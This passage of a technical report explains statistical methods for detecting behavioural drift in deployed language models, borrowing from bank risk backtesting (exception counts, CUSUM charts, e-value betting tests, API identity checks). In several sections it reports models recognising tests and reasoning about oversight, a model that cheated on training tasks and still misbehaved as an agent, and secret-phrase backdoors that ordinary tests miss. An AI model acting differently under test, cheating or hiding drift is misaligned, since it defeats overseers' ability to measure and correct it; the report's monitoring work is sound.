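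Pope and colleagues used this method to compare versions of a model on up to 135 categories of behaviour. After a Llama model was trained on another model's written reasoning, an average of 108 categories showed a confirmed difference, of which about five could be false at a false discovery rate of 5%. After a narrower edit to a model's knowledge, the average was 41, with a standard deviation of 12 between repeated runs. The list of changed behaviours can therefore vary a good deal from run to run, even when most of the differences on it are real.

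Neither correction accounts for how much each behaviour matters, but an evaluator can do so by dividing the 5% unequally. If the five most important behaviours share half of it, each has a limit of 20 failures and a 53% chance that a doubling is detected. The limit for each of the other 195 rises to 24, and the chance of detecting a doubling falls to 21%. The evaluator has to choose the five before seeing any results, because choosing them afterwards would bring back the false alarms. These calculations cover only one day, and testing every day creates further chances of a false alarm.

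## Has the model changed, or has its use?

A bank can lose more than its VaR even if its model is sound, because its positions can change during the day. Suppose a bank starts the day with €1 million of shares and a VaR of €23,300. At noon a trader buys another €1 million of the same shares, and in the afternoon their price falls by 1.5%. The bank loses €30,000, which is an exception, but the shares that the forecast covered lost only €15,000, which is within the VaR.

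This is why the Basel Committee has banks count exceptions on both actual and hypothetical profit and loss. In 1996 it only urged banks to develop both tests, but the current rules require them. The hypothetical figure leaves out the day's trades, so it tests the VaR calculation on its own. The actual figure can show that a correctly calculated VaR still misses risks that traders take during the day. The higher of the two counts applies, so a bank can't excuse frequent large losses by pointing out that its calculation was right.

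For a language model, a fixed set of test questions resembles hypothetical profit and loss because the questions stay the same. A random sample of each day's live requests resembles actual profit and loss. The Basel Committee warns that trading during the day adds volatility to actual results, which can cause exceptions that don't come from a flaw in the risk model. Fees distorted the results in the other direction until the rules excluded them. Changes in live traffic can also distort a language model's failure rate in either direction. More attempts to defeat its safeguards would raise the rate, and more easy requests would lower it.

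### Reading two alarms together

The assistant in the earlier example fails on 1% of coding questions and 6% of medical ones. Its battery has 400 coding and 100 medical prompts, and live traffic had the same proportions at validation. If an evaluator also judges 500 live requests a day, each sample should average ten failures, so both can use a limit of 19 failures.

| Battery | Live sample | Likely explanations |
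|---|---|---|
| No alarm | No alarm | No large change, or changes that cancel out |
| No alarm | Alarm | Users ask for harder things, or the system has changed in ways the battery does not reach |
| Alarm | No alarm | The system has changed on requests that users seldom make, or the battery is out of date |
| Alarm | Alarm | The system has changed, or the judge has |

When medical questions rise to 40% of live traffic, the live failure rate reaches 3%, as before. The live sample should then have three or four exceptions in 20 days, while the battery will most likely have none.

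Now suppose medical questions fall to 2% of traffic and an update raises the model's failure rate on them from 6% to 15%. The battery averages 19 failures a day, but the live failure rate is 1.3%, lower than at validation. The fault affects few users, although it could be serious for those who ask about medicine.

An evaluator who followed the Basel rule and kept only the larger count would get an alarm in both cases, but could not compare the two counts to help explain it.

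Live failure rates also change considerably without a new model. Williams and colleagues measured weekly rates of misbehaviour in ChatGPT and found that, for the median category, they varied more within a release than between neighbouring releases. Some of the variation within a release may come from changes to the system prompt rather than from users. A live alarm alone is therefore weak evidence that the model has changed.

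### Does the battery track live behaviour?

Banks use a separate test, the profit-and-loss attribution test, to check whether a risk model properly represents a trading desk's positions. A risk model often uses simpler pricing formulas than the desk does, and it may leave out some factors that affect prices. The test compares the daily hypothetical profit and loss, $H$, with the daily profit and loss that the risk model calculates for the same positions, $R$. It uses two measures over 250 trading days.

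The Spearman correlation checks whether the two figures have their good and bad days together. The bank ranks the 250 values of each from lowest to highest and calculates the correlation between the ranks:

$$r_S = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(\mathrm{rank}_H,\ \mathrm{rank}_R)}{\sigma_{\mathrm{rank}_H}\ \sigma_{\mathrm{rank}_R}}.$$

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distance checks whether gains and losses of each size are equally common in both. If $F_H(x)$ and $F_R(x)$ are the shares of days on which each figure is at most $x$, the distance is

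$$KS = \max_x \left| F_H(x) - F_R(x) \right|.$$

| Zone | Spearman correlation | KS distance | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Above 0.80 | and below 0.09 | None |
| Amber | Neither green nor red | Neither green nor red | Extra capital |
| Red | Below 0.70 | or above 0.12 | The desk must use the regulators' standard formula |

Each measure catches errors that the other misses. If the risk model always calculates half the true gain or loss, the Spearman correlation is a perfect 1, but for normally distributed results the KS distance is about 0.16, which is in the red zone. If the risk model has the right gains and losses on the wrong days, the KS distance is zero, but the mismatch lowers the correlation.

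Regulators are still unsure about the test. LSEG's *Regulators reassessing the FRTB Internal Models Approach* describes a March 2026 US proposal to drop the Spearman correlation and attach no automatic consequences to failure for three years. Without the correlation, a model with the right results on the wrong days would pass. The UK's regulator has proposed monitoring the test for three years instead of one before it can affect capital. According to FIN.'s *PRA consults on final Basel 3.1 element*, this would give the regulator time to gather data and confirm the calibration.

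An evaluator could not apply the same test unchanged to daily failure rates. If a system has not changed, the daily ups and downs in the battery and the live sample may be due to chance alone, so the correlation between them would be near zero even for an excellent battery. Banks avoid this problem because the same market moves drive both figures. The KS thresholds would also be too strict. A battery with a 2% failure rate and a live sample with 2.2% would have a KS distance of about 0.12, which is at the edge of the red zone.

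It makes more sense to compare many behaviours at once. Williams and colleagues published forecast and live rates for nine kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment and extremism, in GPT-5.4's replies. The Spearman correlation between the two sets of rates is 0.93, although six of the nine forecasts were too low. For harassment, the forecast was 36.5 per 100,000 replies and the live rate was 63.4. But a high correlation is easy to get, because some kinds of content are much more common than others in every version.

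Predicting the direction of change is a harder test. Over three model updates, the live rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Forecasts based on ordinary past conversations predicted the direction in 12 of them. OpenAI's sets of challenging prompts, which had made earlier models misbehave, predicted it in only seven. Three of the six misses were for extremism, where the challenging prompts produced no failures before or after the updates. In another miss, the live rate of content about violent wrongdoing fell by about a third, while failures on the challenging prompts rose from 2.1% to 2.9%.

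A battery of hard prompts can therefore be right that a system has changed and still mislead an evaluator about what users experience.

### Separating the requests from the answers

An input shift is a change in what users ask. A behaviour shift is a change in how the system responds to the same requests. If $w_k$ is the share of requests on topic $k$ and $f_k$ is the failure rate on that topic, the overall failure rate is

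$$f = \sum_k w_k f_k.$$

An input shift changes the shares $w_k$, and a behaviour shift changes the rates $f_k$. *Model Risk Management for LLMs* (Gallagher and Kisiala) calls a change in prompts "data drift" and a change in the relation between prompts and responses "prediction drift". It uses "concept drift" for a change in the responses alone, but many other writers use that term for a change in the relation.

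Suppose the assistant's live failure rate has risen from 2.0% to 3.8%.

| | Share at validation | Share now | Failure rate at validation | Failure rate now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 80% | 60% | 1% | 1% |
| Medical | 20% | 40% | 6% | 8% |
| All requests | 100% | 100% | 2.0% | 3.8% |

To find how much of the rise comes from the new mix of topics, the evaluator weights each topic's old failure rate by its current share of use: 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 6% = 3.0%. The new mix therefore accounts for 1.0 of the 1.8 percentage points, and the change in behaviour for the other 0.8.

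The split depends on the order of the calculation. If the evaluator instead applies today's failure rates to the old shares, the result is 2.4%, so behaviour explains only 0.4 points and the mix explains 1.4. The split varies because medical questions have become both more common and more likely to fail, and part of the increase comes from the two changes together. The 2.4% is better for a drift alarm because it can be compared with the 2.0% accepted at validation. The 3.0% is more useful for planning because it is the failure rate the validated system would have on today's mix of questions.

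Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise. The 100 medical prompts now carry 40% of the weight instead of 20%, so the standard error of a single day's result rises from about 0.6 to 1.0 percentage points. The evaluator can reduce the error by adding medical prompts.

The method fails when users start making a new kind of request. Suppose 10% of requests are now about law, which the battery does not cover, while coding and medical questions make up 54% and 36%. The validated rates for the known topics contribute 2.7 points to the expected failure rate. Legal questions could add from 0 to 10 points, so the expected rate lies between 2.7% and 12.7%. Reweighting cannot narrow this range without an old failure rate for legal questions.

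Broad topics can also hide a shift in use. Suppose half the medical questions at validation were about drug doses, with a failure rate of 10%, and the other half were general questions, with a failure rate of 2%. If three quarters are now about doses, the failure rate for medical questions rises from 6% to 8% even though the system hasn't changed. The 0.8 points that seemed to come from a change in behaviour would then come from the change in use.

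### Running both versions on the same requests

A provider that has kept the validated version can have it write a new last reply for each conversation in a sample of today's, instead of sorting requests into topics. If the validated version also fails on 3.8% of today's requests, the requests have become harder. If it fails on 3.0%, the current version is worse.

Williams and colleagues used a similar comparison to explain the errors in their forecasts. They had GPT-5.4 reply to old conversations from GPT-5.2's time in service and to newer ones from its own, then compared both with its live behaviour. If $r_{\text{old}}$ and $r_{\text{new}}$ are the simulated failure rates on the two sets of conversations, the forecast error splits into two factors:

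$$\frac{r_{\text{old}}}{r_{\text{live}}} = \frac{r_{\text{old}}}{r_{\text{new}}} \times \frac{r_{\text{new}}}{r_{\text{live}}}.$$

The first factor reflects the change in conversations, and the second reflects differences between the simulation and the live service. With a perfect simulation, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5, instead of 21 for calculator hacking. In the worst cases, changes in use therefore mattered much less than flaws in the simulation. But the two models' periods in service were close together, and Williams and colleagues caution that the result may not hold when a new model can do things that its predecessor could not.

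Another method is to run both versions in the live service. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) proposes sending a small share of traffic, such as 10%, to a new version while the old one handles the rest. If the software assigns requests at random, a shift in use affects both versions equally and cannot explain a difference between them. If the behaviour being tracked appeared in 2% of 9,000 requests on the old version and 3% of 1,000 on the new, the difference would be about two standard errors. The comparison normally ends when the new version takes over, so a provider that wants to detect later drift this way must keep the old version available.

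### Rolling and frozen baselines

A frozen baseline stays as it was at validation, while a rolling one is updated with recent results, so it hides slow drift. Suppose the failure rate on the battery starts at 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points a month. The rolling limit in this table applies the usual 1% rule to the previous month's rate.

| Months since validation | Failure rate | Frozen limit | Chance of an exception | Rolling limit | Chance of an exception |
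|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 19 | 0.7% | 19 | 0.7% |
| 6 | 2.6% | 19 | 6.7% | 22 | 1.3% |
| 12 | 3.2% | 19 | 25% | 26 | 1.2% |

Over the year, the frozen limit should produce about 30 exceptions. The rolling limit should produce about four, roughly what a 1% false alarm rate would produce with no drift. Comparing each month's total with the previous month's has the same weakness. The monthly total is around 300 failures and rises by about 15 each month, while the difference between two months has a standard deviation of about 24. Compared with the first month, however, the rise after a year is more than six standard deviations.

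A frozen baseline has the opposite fault, because it can raise an alarm when only the test battery has become outdated. Suppose one prompt goes out of date every two months. A question about a drug's approved dose, for example, may have a new correct answer, so the judge marks a good response as a failure. After a year, six prompts always fail, and an unchanged system's failure rate seems to have drifted from 2.0% to about 3.2%, as in the table.

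The evaluator can tell stale prompts from a general decline in the model by looking at which prompts fail. Stale prompts fail every day, whereas failures from a general decline are spread across the battery. The validated version of the model, if still available, will also fail the stale prompts.

Old prompts may also stop resembling what people ask. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts using WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 using recent conversations. WildChat's users had agreed to publish their chats in return for free access, so the two sets of conversations differed in more than age. Forecasts from the old conversations still correctly predicted which of two models would behave better in about 64% of comparisons.

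*RADE* recommends testing each update on two sets of prompts, a permanent one and a fresh one that reflects changes in use. The permanent set allows comparison with the validated version, and the fresh set covers uses that the permanent set now misses. An evaluator who replaces the baseline should compare the new version with the original as well as with its immediate predecessor. Otherwise twelve updates could each add an acceptable 0.1 points, and the total increase of 1.2 points would go unnoticed.

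Leaked prompts are a different problem, because they make a system look better than it is. If a provider trains on some of the test prompts, even by accident, the system may learn to pass them without improving elsewhere. Suppose half the battery leaks and the system stops failing those 250 prompts. If its failure rate on the other 250 then doubles to 4%, the daily total is still ten failures. The evaluator can check for leaks by comparing the system's failure rate on the old prompts with its rate on new, private ones of the same kind.

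Training on material that resembles a test can have a similar effect. Kaplan describes an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which a model had learned to cheat on its training tasks. Safety training on chat-style prompts then made the model look well behaved in chat tests, but it still misbehaved as an agent carrying out tasks with tools.

The judge can change too, especially if it is a commercial AI model that its provider updates. After OpenAI changed its graders, Williams and colleagues used recalculated rates for GPT-5 to compare it with later models. Any evaluator who has kept the baseline answers can also recalculate the baseline rates when the judge changes.

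### A change that reasoning hides

Whether the battery detects drift can depend partly on whether the model's reasoning is switched on. With reasoning off, Kaplan's Qwen models drifted steadily further on self-interest as the share of harmful answers in their medical training grew. With reasoning on, training with up to 75% harmful answers had no detectable effect, but the rate of acceptable answers fell by about 9 percentage points at 90% and 12 at 100%.

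The pattern was similar for new medical questions. After training on data in which 75% of the answers were harmful, the model gave harmful advice on 2% of these questions with reasoning on and 42% with reasoning off. Measurements of the model's internal activations also showed that training had changed it. After the same training, the measure closest to self-interest had moved 71% of the way to the value it reached after training on only harmful answers.

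A little reasoning hid most of the change. When Kaplan allowed the model 256 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning, the drift at the 75% dose shrank from 21 points to 5. Even replacing the reasoning with repeated dots seemed to hide some of the change, though this result was less certain. One possible explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers without it. Another is that reasoning allows the model's original safety training to influence its answers more strongly again. Kaplan's experiments do not show which explanation is right.

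This finding complicates the choice between a changed model and a changed use. The table gives the share of acceptable answers on self-interest.

| Training | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice only | 97% | 88% |
| 75% harmful advice | 95% | 57% |

Suppose a customer deploys the second model with reasoning on and later turns it off to save money. Acceptable answers then fall by 38 points. The change log records only a new setting, so the evaluator might blame the way the customer uses the model. But when reasoning is turned off in the model trained on correct advice, acceptable answers fall by only 9 points. Most of the customer's 38-point fall therefore comes from a change already present in the model, which the new setting exposed. Running the battery in both settings before the switch would have revealed it.

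Kaplan's result comes from one small reasoning model, and nobody knows whether reasoning hides drift as completely in larger ones.

### When a system recognises a test

A battery is also a poor guide to live behaviour if the system acts differently when it recognises a test, and recent models often can recognise one. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. For every group of conventional tests, it labelled at least 98.9% of the records as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The tests were often recognisable from their format, such as exam-style questions.

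Recognising a test does not always change what a model does. In Williams and colleagues' alignment tests, which check for behaviour such as scheming or cheating, GPT-5.2's reasoning included discussion of how it was being overseen in 62 to 76% of samples, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. A monitoring model classified some of this reasoning as affecting GPT-5.2's decisions. But Kaplan cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues in which models behaved much the same whether or not they wrote that they were being tested. The size of the effect probably depends on the model and the test.

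Two AI judges rated Kaplan's own questions 6 out of 7 on average for how much they looked like tests. But the self-interest questions that looked most like tests showed no more or less drift than the others. This is some evidence that recognising a test did not distort the results, although Kaplan did not study models that hide drift on purpose.

If recognising tests has the same effect on the system's behaviour before and after an update, that effect largely cancels out in a comparison, as a judge's constant bias does. But if the update makes the system better at recognising tests, its failure rate on the battery could fall while its behaviour towards users stays the same or gets worse.

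Prompts from real conversations reduce this risk. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 continue earlier ChatGPT conversations, all three measures of test awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in live use. An evaluator could therefore replace some written prompts with real conversations, where privacy rules allow, and check whether results on the two groups still change together after each update.

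## Can drift be detected sooner?

Even a good battery needs time to produce enough exceptions to act on. Suppose an update raises the failure rate in the running example from 2% to 3%, and it stays there. Each day then has a 17.7% chance of an exception (19 or more failures). The fifth exception, which starts the amber zone for banks, comes after 28 days on average, and the tenth, which starts the red zone, after 56. The battery's own boundaries of four and eight exceptions shorten the wait to 23 and 45 days, but most of the dated changes to Claude and ChatGPT were over in less time than that.

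The individual failures provide the same evidence much faster. The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable the results are if the failure rate is 3% than if it is 2%. Each failure multiplies the ratio by 0.03/0.02, or 1.5, and each acceptable answer multiplies it by 0.97/0.98, or about 0.99. On a natural-log scale, a day with $X$ failures adds

$$\ell = X \ln\frac{0.03}{0.02} + (500 - X)\ln\frac{0.97}{0.98} = 0.4157X - 5.128.$$

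At a 3% failure rate, the average day has 15 failures and adds 1.11 to the log of the ratio. If the evaluator raises the alarm when the ratio reaches 100 (4.61 on the log scale), an unchanged system has at most a 1% chance of ever triggering it. The changed system would take 4.2 days to reach that threshold at the average rate. In practice it takes slightly more than five days on average, because the evaluator checks only at the end of each day and the total usually exceeds the threshold by then.

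This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the evaluator knows the new rate would be 3%, starts the test on the day of the change, has measured the 2% baseline exactly and gets independent answers. Practical methods have to relax the first two assumptions, which makes detection somewhat slower.

### The trouble with looking every day

An ordinary significance test is designed for one look at a sample of fixed size. Suppose an evaluator instead adds each day's failures to a running total, applies a two-sided 5% test to it every evening, and stops at the first significant result. This procedure would wrongly flag an unchanged system about 14% of the time within five days, about 25% within 20 days, and about 37% within 100 days. If the testing never stopped, a false alarm would eventually be certain, because each test is another opportunity for random variation to produce a significant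 result.

A Bonferroni correction for 20 planned looks would prevent this, but it reduces power and requires choosing an end date in advance. Sequential tests avoid the problem by using a limit that accounts for every look.

### Cumulative-sum charts

A likelihood ratio that starts at validation becomes slower to detect drift the longer the system stays unchanged. Its logarithm falls by an average of 0.97 a day while there is no change. After 100 days without change it is about −97, and a rise to 3% would then take three months to bring it up to the alarm limit.

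The cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, solves this by never letting the score fall below zero:

$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + \ell_t), \qquad \text{alarm when } C_t \ge h.$$

The chart is easier to use in units of failures. Each day, the evaluator adds that day's failures to the score, subtracts 12.34, and resets the score to zero if it is negative. With $h = 4.61$, the chart raises an alarm when the score reaches 11.1. Suppose there are 10, 14, 17, 16 and 18 failures on five consecutive days. The scores are 0, 1.7, 6.3, 10.0 and 15.6, so the chart raises an alarm on the fifth day, although no day had 19 failures.

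The table compares average delays. The chart's figures are close approximations that assume its score is zero when the change happens.

| New failure rate | Fifth exception | CUSUM alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 101 days | 17 days |
| 3% | 28 days | 5 days |
| 4% | 8 days | 2 days |

The comparison slightly overstates the chart's advantage, because the chart also gives more false alarms. An unchanged system would set off the chart about once in 500 days, but would have five exceptions within 250 days only about once in seven years. Raising the chart's limit from 11.1 to about 15 makes its false alarms equally rare and adds one or two days to the five it takes to detect drift.

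An evaluator could also treat every exception as an alarm. That would detect the rise to 3% in 5.6 days, almost as quickly as the chart, but an unchanged system would cause a false alarm every five months.

The evaluator has to tune the chart to a particular change. This one is tuned to a rise to 3%, so a rise to 2.5% increases the score by only 0.16 failures a day. Most of the score's movement towards the limit then comes from random variation. A second chart tuned to 2.5% would help detect small changes sooner but add more false alarms.

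### Testing by betting

A CUSUM chart limits how often false alarms happen, but one will eventually occur. Another family of tests can limit the chance of a false alarm over the whole life of the system. These tests work like a gambler betting against the claim that nothing has changed.

The gambler starts with €1 and stakes everything on each response. A failure multiplies the stake by 1.5, and an acceptable answer multiplies it by 0.97/0.98, or about 0.99. If the failure rate is still 2%, the bet is fair, because 0.02 × 1.5 + 0.98 × 0.97/0.98 = 1. A day with 10 failures reduces the gambler's money to 38% of what it was that morning, a day with 15 triples it, and a day with 19 multiplies it by 16. The gambler's wealth is the likelihood ratio from the start of the section.

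Oestmann and Dickhaus (2026), in *On E-Backtesting*, set out the general definitions. An e-variable is a quantity that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. The result of one fair €1 bet is an example. An e-process is a sequence of such quantities whose expected value stays at or below 1 whenever the gambler decides to stop, provided the decision uses only what has already happened. The wealth $W_t$ in a series of fair bets is an e-process. Ville's inequality then gives

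$$P\left(\sup_{t} W_t \ge \frac{1}{\alpha}\right) \le \alpha.$$

To keep the false alarm rate to at most 1%, the evaluator raises the alarm when the gambler's €1 has become €100. If the system is unchanged, this happens at most 1% of the time. If it happened more often, a gambler who always stopped at €100 would leave with more than €1 on average, which is impossible with fair bets. The evaluator can therefore check the gambler's wealth every day, or every minute, without increasing the false alarm rate above 1%.

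The gambler does not know when a change will come, and money bet too early will mostly be lost by then. One remedy is to divide the €1 in advance, setting aside a share of $1/(k(k+1))$ for a bet that opens on day $k$. Half goes on the first day, a sixth on the second and so on, and the shares add up to €1. If the failure rate rises to 3% on day 100, the bet that opens that day has only 1/10,100 of the total, so the alarm takes up to 14 days on average instead of five. The extra nine days are needed for the 1% limit to hold indefinitely.

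The gambler also doesn't know how large the change will be. If the bets are designed for a 3% rate but the true rate is 2.5%, the gambler's money grows very slowly and would take more than two months to reach €100. The gambler can spread the money over several possible rates or adjust the bets as results come in. Both methods are fair as long as the gambler places each bet before seeing its result.

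The guarantee fails, however, if the bets are not fair. In the earlier example, the system's failure rate is 1.5% on some days and 2.5% on others. The average is still 2%, but the gambler's money is multiplied by an average of 1.9 a day instead of 1, so Ville's inequality no longer applies and the false alarm rate can exceed 1%. Permanent differences between prompts don't cause this problem if the answers are independent, because the expected multiplier is then 1 or less.

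### Betting on two versions at once

Richter and colleagues built a betting test for language models that doesn't require the evaluator to know the baseline rate or the size of the change. It gives each prompt to both the validated version and the current one, and a scoring program rates both answers from 0 to 1. A small neural network $\phi$, trained on the earlier results, then bets on how the two sets of scores differ. For a batch of $b$ prompts with old scores $s_i$ and new scores $s'_i$, the wealth is multiplied by

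$$S_t = \prod_{i=1}^{b} \frac{1 + \phi_{t-1}(s_i) - \phi_{t-1}(s'_i)}{e^{\epsilon}}.$$

If the versions behave identically, the network's gains and losses cancel on average. Dividing by $e^{\epsilon}$, where $\epsilon$ is the evaluator's tolerance, reduces the return on every bet, so a difference within the tolerance cannot increase the wealth on average. After each batch, the network trains on all the results so far, and the test continues until the wealth reaches 20, the threshold for a 5% false alarm rate.

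To measure the test's power to detect changes, Richter and colleagues trained the safety behaviour out of three open models, Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral, and saved ten altered copies of each during training. The prompts came from a public set designed to draw out toxic language, and an automatic service scored the toxicity of the answers. With zero tolerance and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected almost 80% of even the least altered copies of Llama 3 over repeated runs. More heavily altered copies took fewer prompts to detect, often a few hundred. At 500 prompts a day, 2,000 prompts would take four days.

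When both sets of answers came from the same unaltered model, the test raised false alarms in fewer than 5% of runs. Each model had only 24 runs, so this means at most one false alarm per model. So few runs are weak evidence on their own, but Ville's inequality gives a stronger reason to believe the rate is below 5%.

The false alarm rate is less certain when the tolerance is above zero. For one version, three of 24 runs raised an alarm at tolerances that should have covered the difference. A test with a true rate of 5% would raise at least that many about 12% of the time, so this could plausibly be chance. The tolerance may also have been slightly wrong. Richter and colleagues had to estimate the distance between versions, and for the more altered copies the estimate was still growing when they ran out of prompts. If an evaluator sets a tolerance from a small sample, the same change may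 therefore look bigger in a larger sample.

In the translation study, a different model, Aya 23, stood in for an updated Llama 3. Llama 3 averaged 0.168 on a standard score of translation quality, or 0.177 with worked examples in its prompt, while Aya averaged 0.297. The tolerance covered the effect of the worked examples, and the test detected the switch to Aya in nearly every run after only 100 prompts.

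As in other paired comparisons, server effects that both versions share should largely cancel, but the evaluator needs access to the validated version and must collect twice as many answers. Richter and colleagues also warn that the test is not designed for very isolated changes, such as a backdoor that only a secret phrase triggers. Ordinary prompts would never contain the phrase, so a test that uses them would miss the backdoor.

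### Betting against a bank's forecast

Banks could use the same method. Wang, Wang and Ziegel (2025), in *E-backtesting*, treat each trading day as a bet against the bank's risk forecast. For a 99% VaR, a €1 bet pays €100 if there is an exception and nothing otherwise, which is fair if exceptions have a 1% chance. Staking everything would lead to ruin on the first ordinary day, so the supervisor stakes a small share $\lambda_t$ of the wealth and keeps the rest:

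$$W_t = W_{t-1}\,(1 - \lambda_t + \lambda_t e_t), \qquad e_t = \begin{cases} 100 & \text{if } L_t > \mathrm{VaR}_t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

With a constant stake of 2%, each exception multiplies the wealth by 2.98 and each ordinary day by 0.98. Five exceptions in 100 days turn €1 into about €34, which is strong evidence against the model, but five in 250 days turn it into only €1.67.

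Betting lets the supervisor look at any time, but it does not make yes-or-no records more informative, so detection is not much faster. If the VaR really covers only 97% of days, the wealth takes roughly 200 trading days to reach €10, even with a stake of 2%, which is close to the best possible. The bank would have its fifth exception after about 167 days.

More of the gain comes from expected shortfall, because there the payoff can depend on the size of the loss. If $r$ is the bank's forecast of 97.5% expected shortfall and $z$ its forecast of 97.5% VaR, the payoff is

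$$e = \frac{\max(L - z,\, 0)}{0.025\,(r - z)}.$$

For the €1 million portfolio of shares, $z$ is €19,600 and $r$ is €23,400. The bet pays about 46 times the stake on a loss of €24,000 and about 2,300 times the stake on a loss of €240,000. If the stake is 1% of the wealth, the smaller loss multiplies the wealth by about 1.5 and the larger one by about 24.

The payoff is fair only if the VaR forecast is correct, or if the bank has been cautious about both VaR and the gap between its VaR and expected shortfall forecasts. *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models* (2026) removes the need for a VaR forecast but requires assumptions about how losses behave over time.

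Wang and colleagues set the stake using past data. Their preferred rule splits the starting money between two strategies, one based on past payoffs and one that applies today's forecasts to past losses. They tested it on 1,000 simulated records of 500 trading days, in which large losses were more common than under a normal distribution. The table compares an accurate forecast of expected shortfall with one from a model that wrongly used a normal distribution.

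| Alarm when €1 becomes | Guaranteed limit on false alarms | Accurate forecasts flagged | Faulty forecasts flagged | Average days to flag a faulty forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €2 | 50% | 12% | 99% | 129 |
| €5 | 20% | 1.7% | 96% | 201 |
| €10 | 10% | 0.5% | 88% | 247 |

False alarms were much rarer than the guarantee allows, so a supervisor could use the lower limits as early warnings. Ruodu Wang, one of the three researchers, suggests four zones: green for no action, yellow for monitoring, orange for investigation and red for rejection. These zones resemble the Basel zones, except that a supervisor can read the result on any day.

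Wang and colleagues found that the method also worked on real prices when they tested forecasts for the NASDAQ share index from January 2005. For the model that assumed normality, €1 became €2 after 540 trading days, around the end of February 2007, and €10 after 713, around the start of November. For a deliberately cautious forecast, 10% above that of a better model, the €1 never reached €2 in 17 years.

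This wide applicability reduces the test's power somewhat. In a simulation where volatility changed partway through, an existing sequential test that assumed a particular model of volatility detected more of the changes, up to 30 days sooner. Wang and colleagues recommend traditional tests when the sample size is fixed and a trustworthy model is available. Similarly, if a language model's baseline distribution is well measured, a CUSUM chart that uses it should detect drift sooner than a test that assumes almost nothing.

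### Is the API serving the same model?

Some tests check only whether an API still serves the same model, regardless of whether it behaves well or badly. They don't need a judge, so they take few resources to run.

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compare a sample of answers from an API with a sample from a reference, such as the published weights or the same API at an earlier date. The test counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same character or word fragment. If answers agree more often within each sample than between the two samples, the models probably differ. With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77% against changes such as lower numerical precision or a hidden watermark in the text. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it, for at most a dollar per test, to 31 services offering Meta's Llama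 models and found that 11 differed from the published weights.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses a much cheaper signal. Some APIs return the log probabilities of the most likely next tokens along with the answer. The researchers send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record these log probabilities. The values vary slightly between identical requests, so the test compares averages over several requests. In a benchmark of small, deliberate changes to five open models, the test could often detect a single step of further training.

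| Test | Chance of scoring a changed model above an unchanged one | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities | 92% | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 88% | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 67% | $146 |

Chauvin and colleagues then followed 189 API endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, about 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected models with published weights, which users might expect to be stable. No provider confirmed a specific change, though one said it made changes regularly. The true frequency could be higher, because the alarm required a jump of 12 standard deviations. Chauvin and colleagues chose that limit by judgement, so it has no calculated false alarm rate, and they mention CUSUM charts as a possible improvement. They also compared each 24 hours with the previous 24, which would hide slow drift as a rolling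 baseline does.

The main obstacle is access to log probabilities, which were returned by only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method that needs only the text of the answers. It searches for prompts on which two next tokens are almost equally likely, so that a tiny change in the model alters how often each appears. On the same benchmark, it performed about as well as methods that use log probabilities and cost a thirtieth as much as the next best text-only method.

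Outsiders have also used these tests to check resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied model equality testing to three unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. At one, the answers sold as GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 differed from the official ones on mathematics and science questions. According to the paper, passing the test would not have certified a service as genuine, because the test covers only the sampled answers.

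Model equality testing is an ordinary fixed-sample test. If an evaluator ran it daily with a 1% false alarm rate, an unchanged API would almost certainly fail at least once within a year. Leshin and colleagues avoid this by combining the two approaches. Their system sends a fixed set of prompts, measures how much the meaning of the answers has changed, and accumulates the evidence with e-values, so it can monitor continuously.

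### Why "different" does not mean "worse"

In Richter and colleagues' translation study, the test raised an alarm because the new model was much better. The test reacts to any difference in the scores, so it would also raise an alarm if a model became less toxic. A CUSUM chart of failures raises one only when failures increase, which is usually what an evaluator wants to know.

Identity tests are even less informative about quality. Gao and colleagues found that the measured distance between two services explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed on programming problems. In some pairs, both services did badly but wrote different wrong answers. One change that Chauvin and colleagues detected seems to have been superficial, since the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same. Rauba and colleagues give the example of "Targeted radiation therapy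 is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy", which may have very different probabilities but give a patient the same advice.

A tiny difference can also be serious. If a model starts giving one wrong drug dose in 10,000 answers, its overall distribution of text hardly changes, and an identity test on ordinary prompts would probably miss the error. Chauvin and colleagues add that a provider could make answers shorter without affecting the first token, the only token their test uses.

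An alarm from an identity test is therefore a reason to run the battery, and silence is not a reason to skip it.

### Choosing a method

The delays below describe different changes, so they indicate the scale of each method rather than a strict ranking.

| Method | Typical delay | False alarms | What the evaluator needs | Ease of explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five exceptions in 250 days | 28 days for a rise from 2% to 3% | About one in seven years | Battery, judge, baseline | Very easy |
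| CUSUM chart | 5 days for the same rise | About one in 500 days | The same | Easy, as a running score |
| Betting on failures | Up to 14 days for the same rise on day 100 | At most a 1% chance, ever | The same | Moderate |
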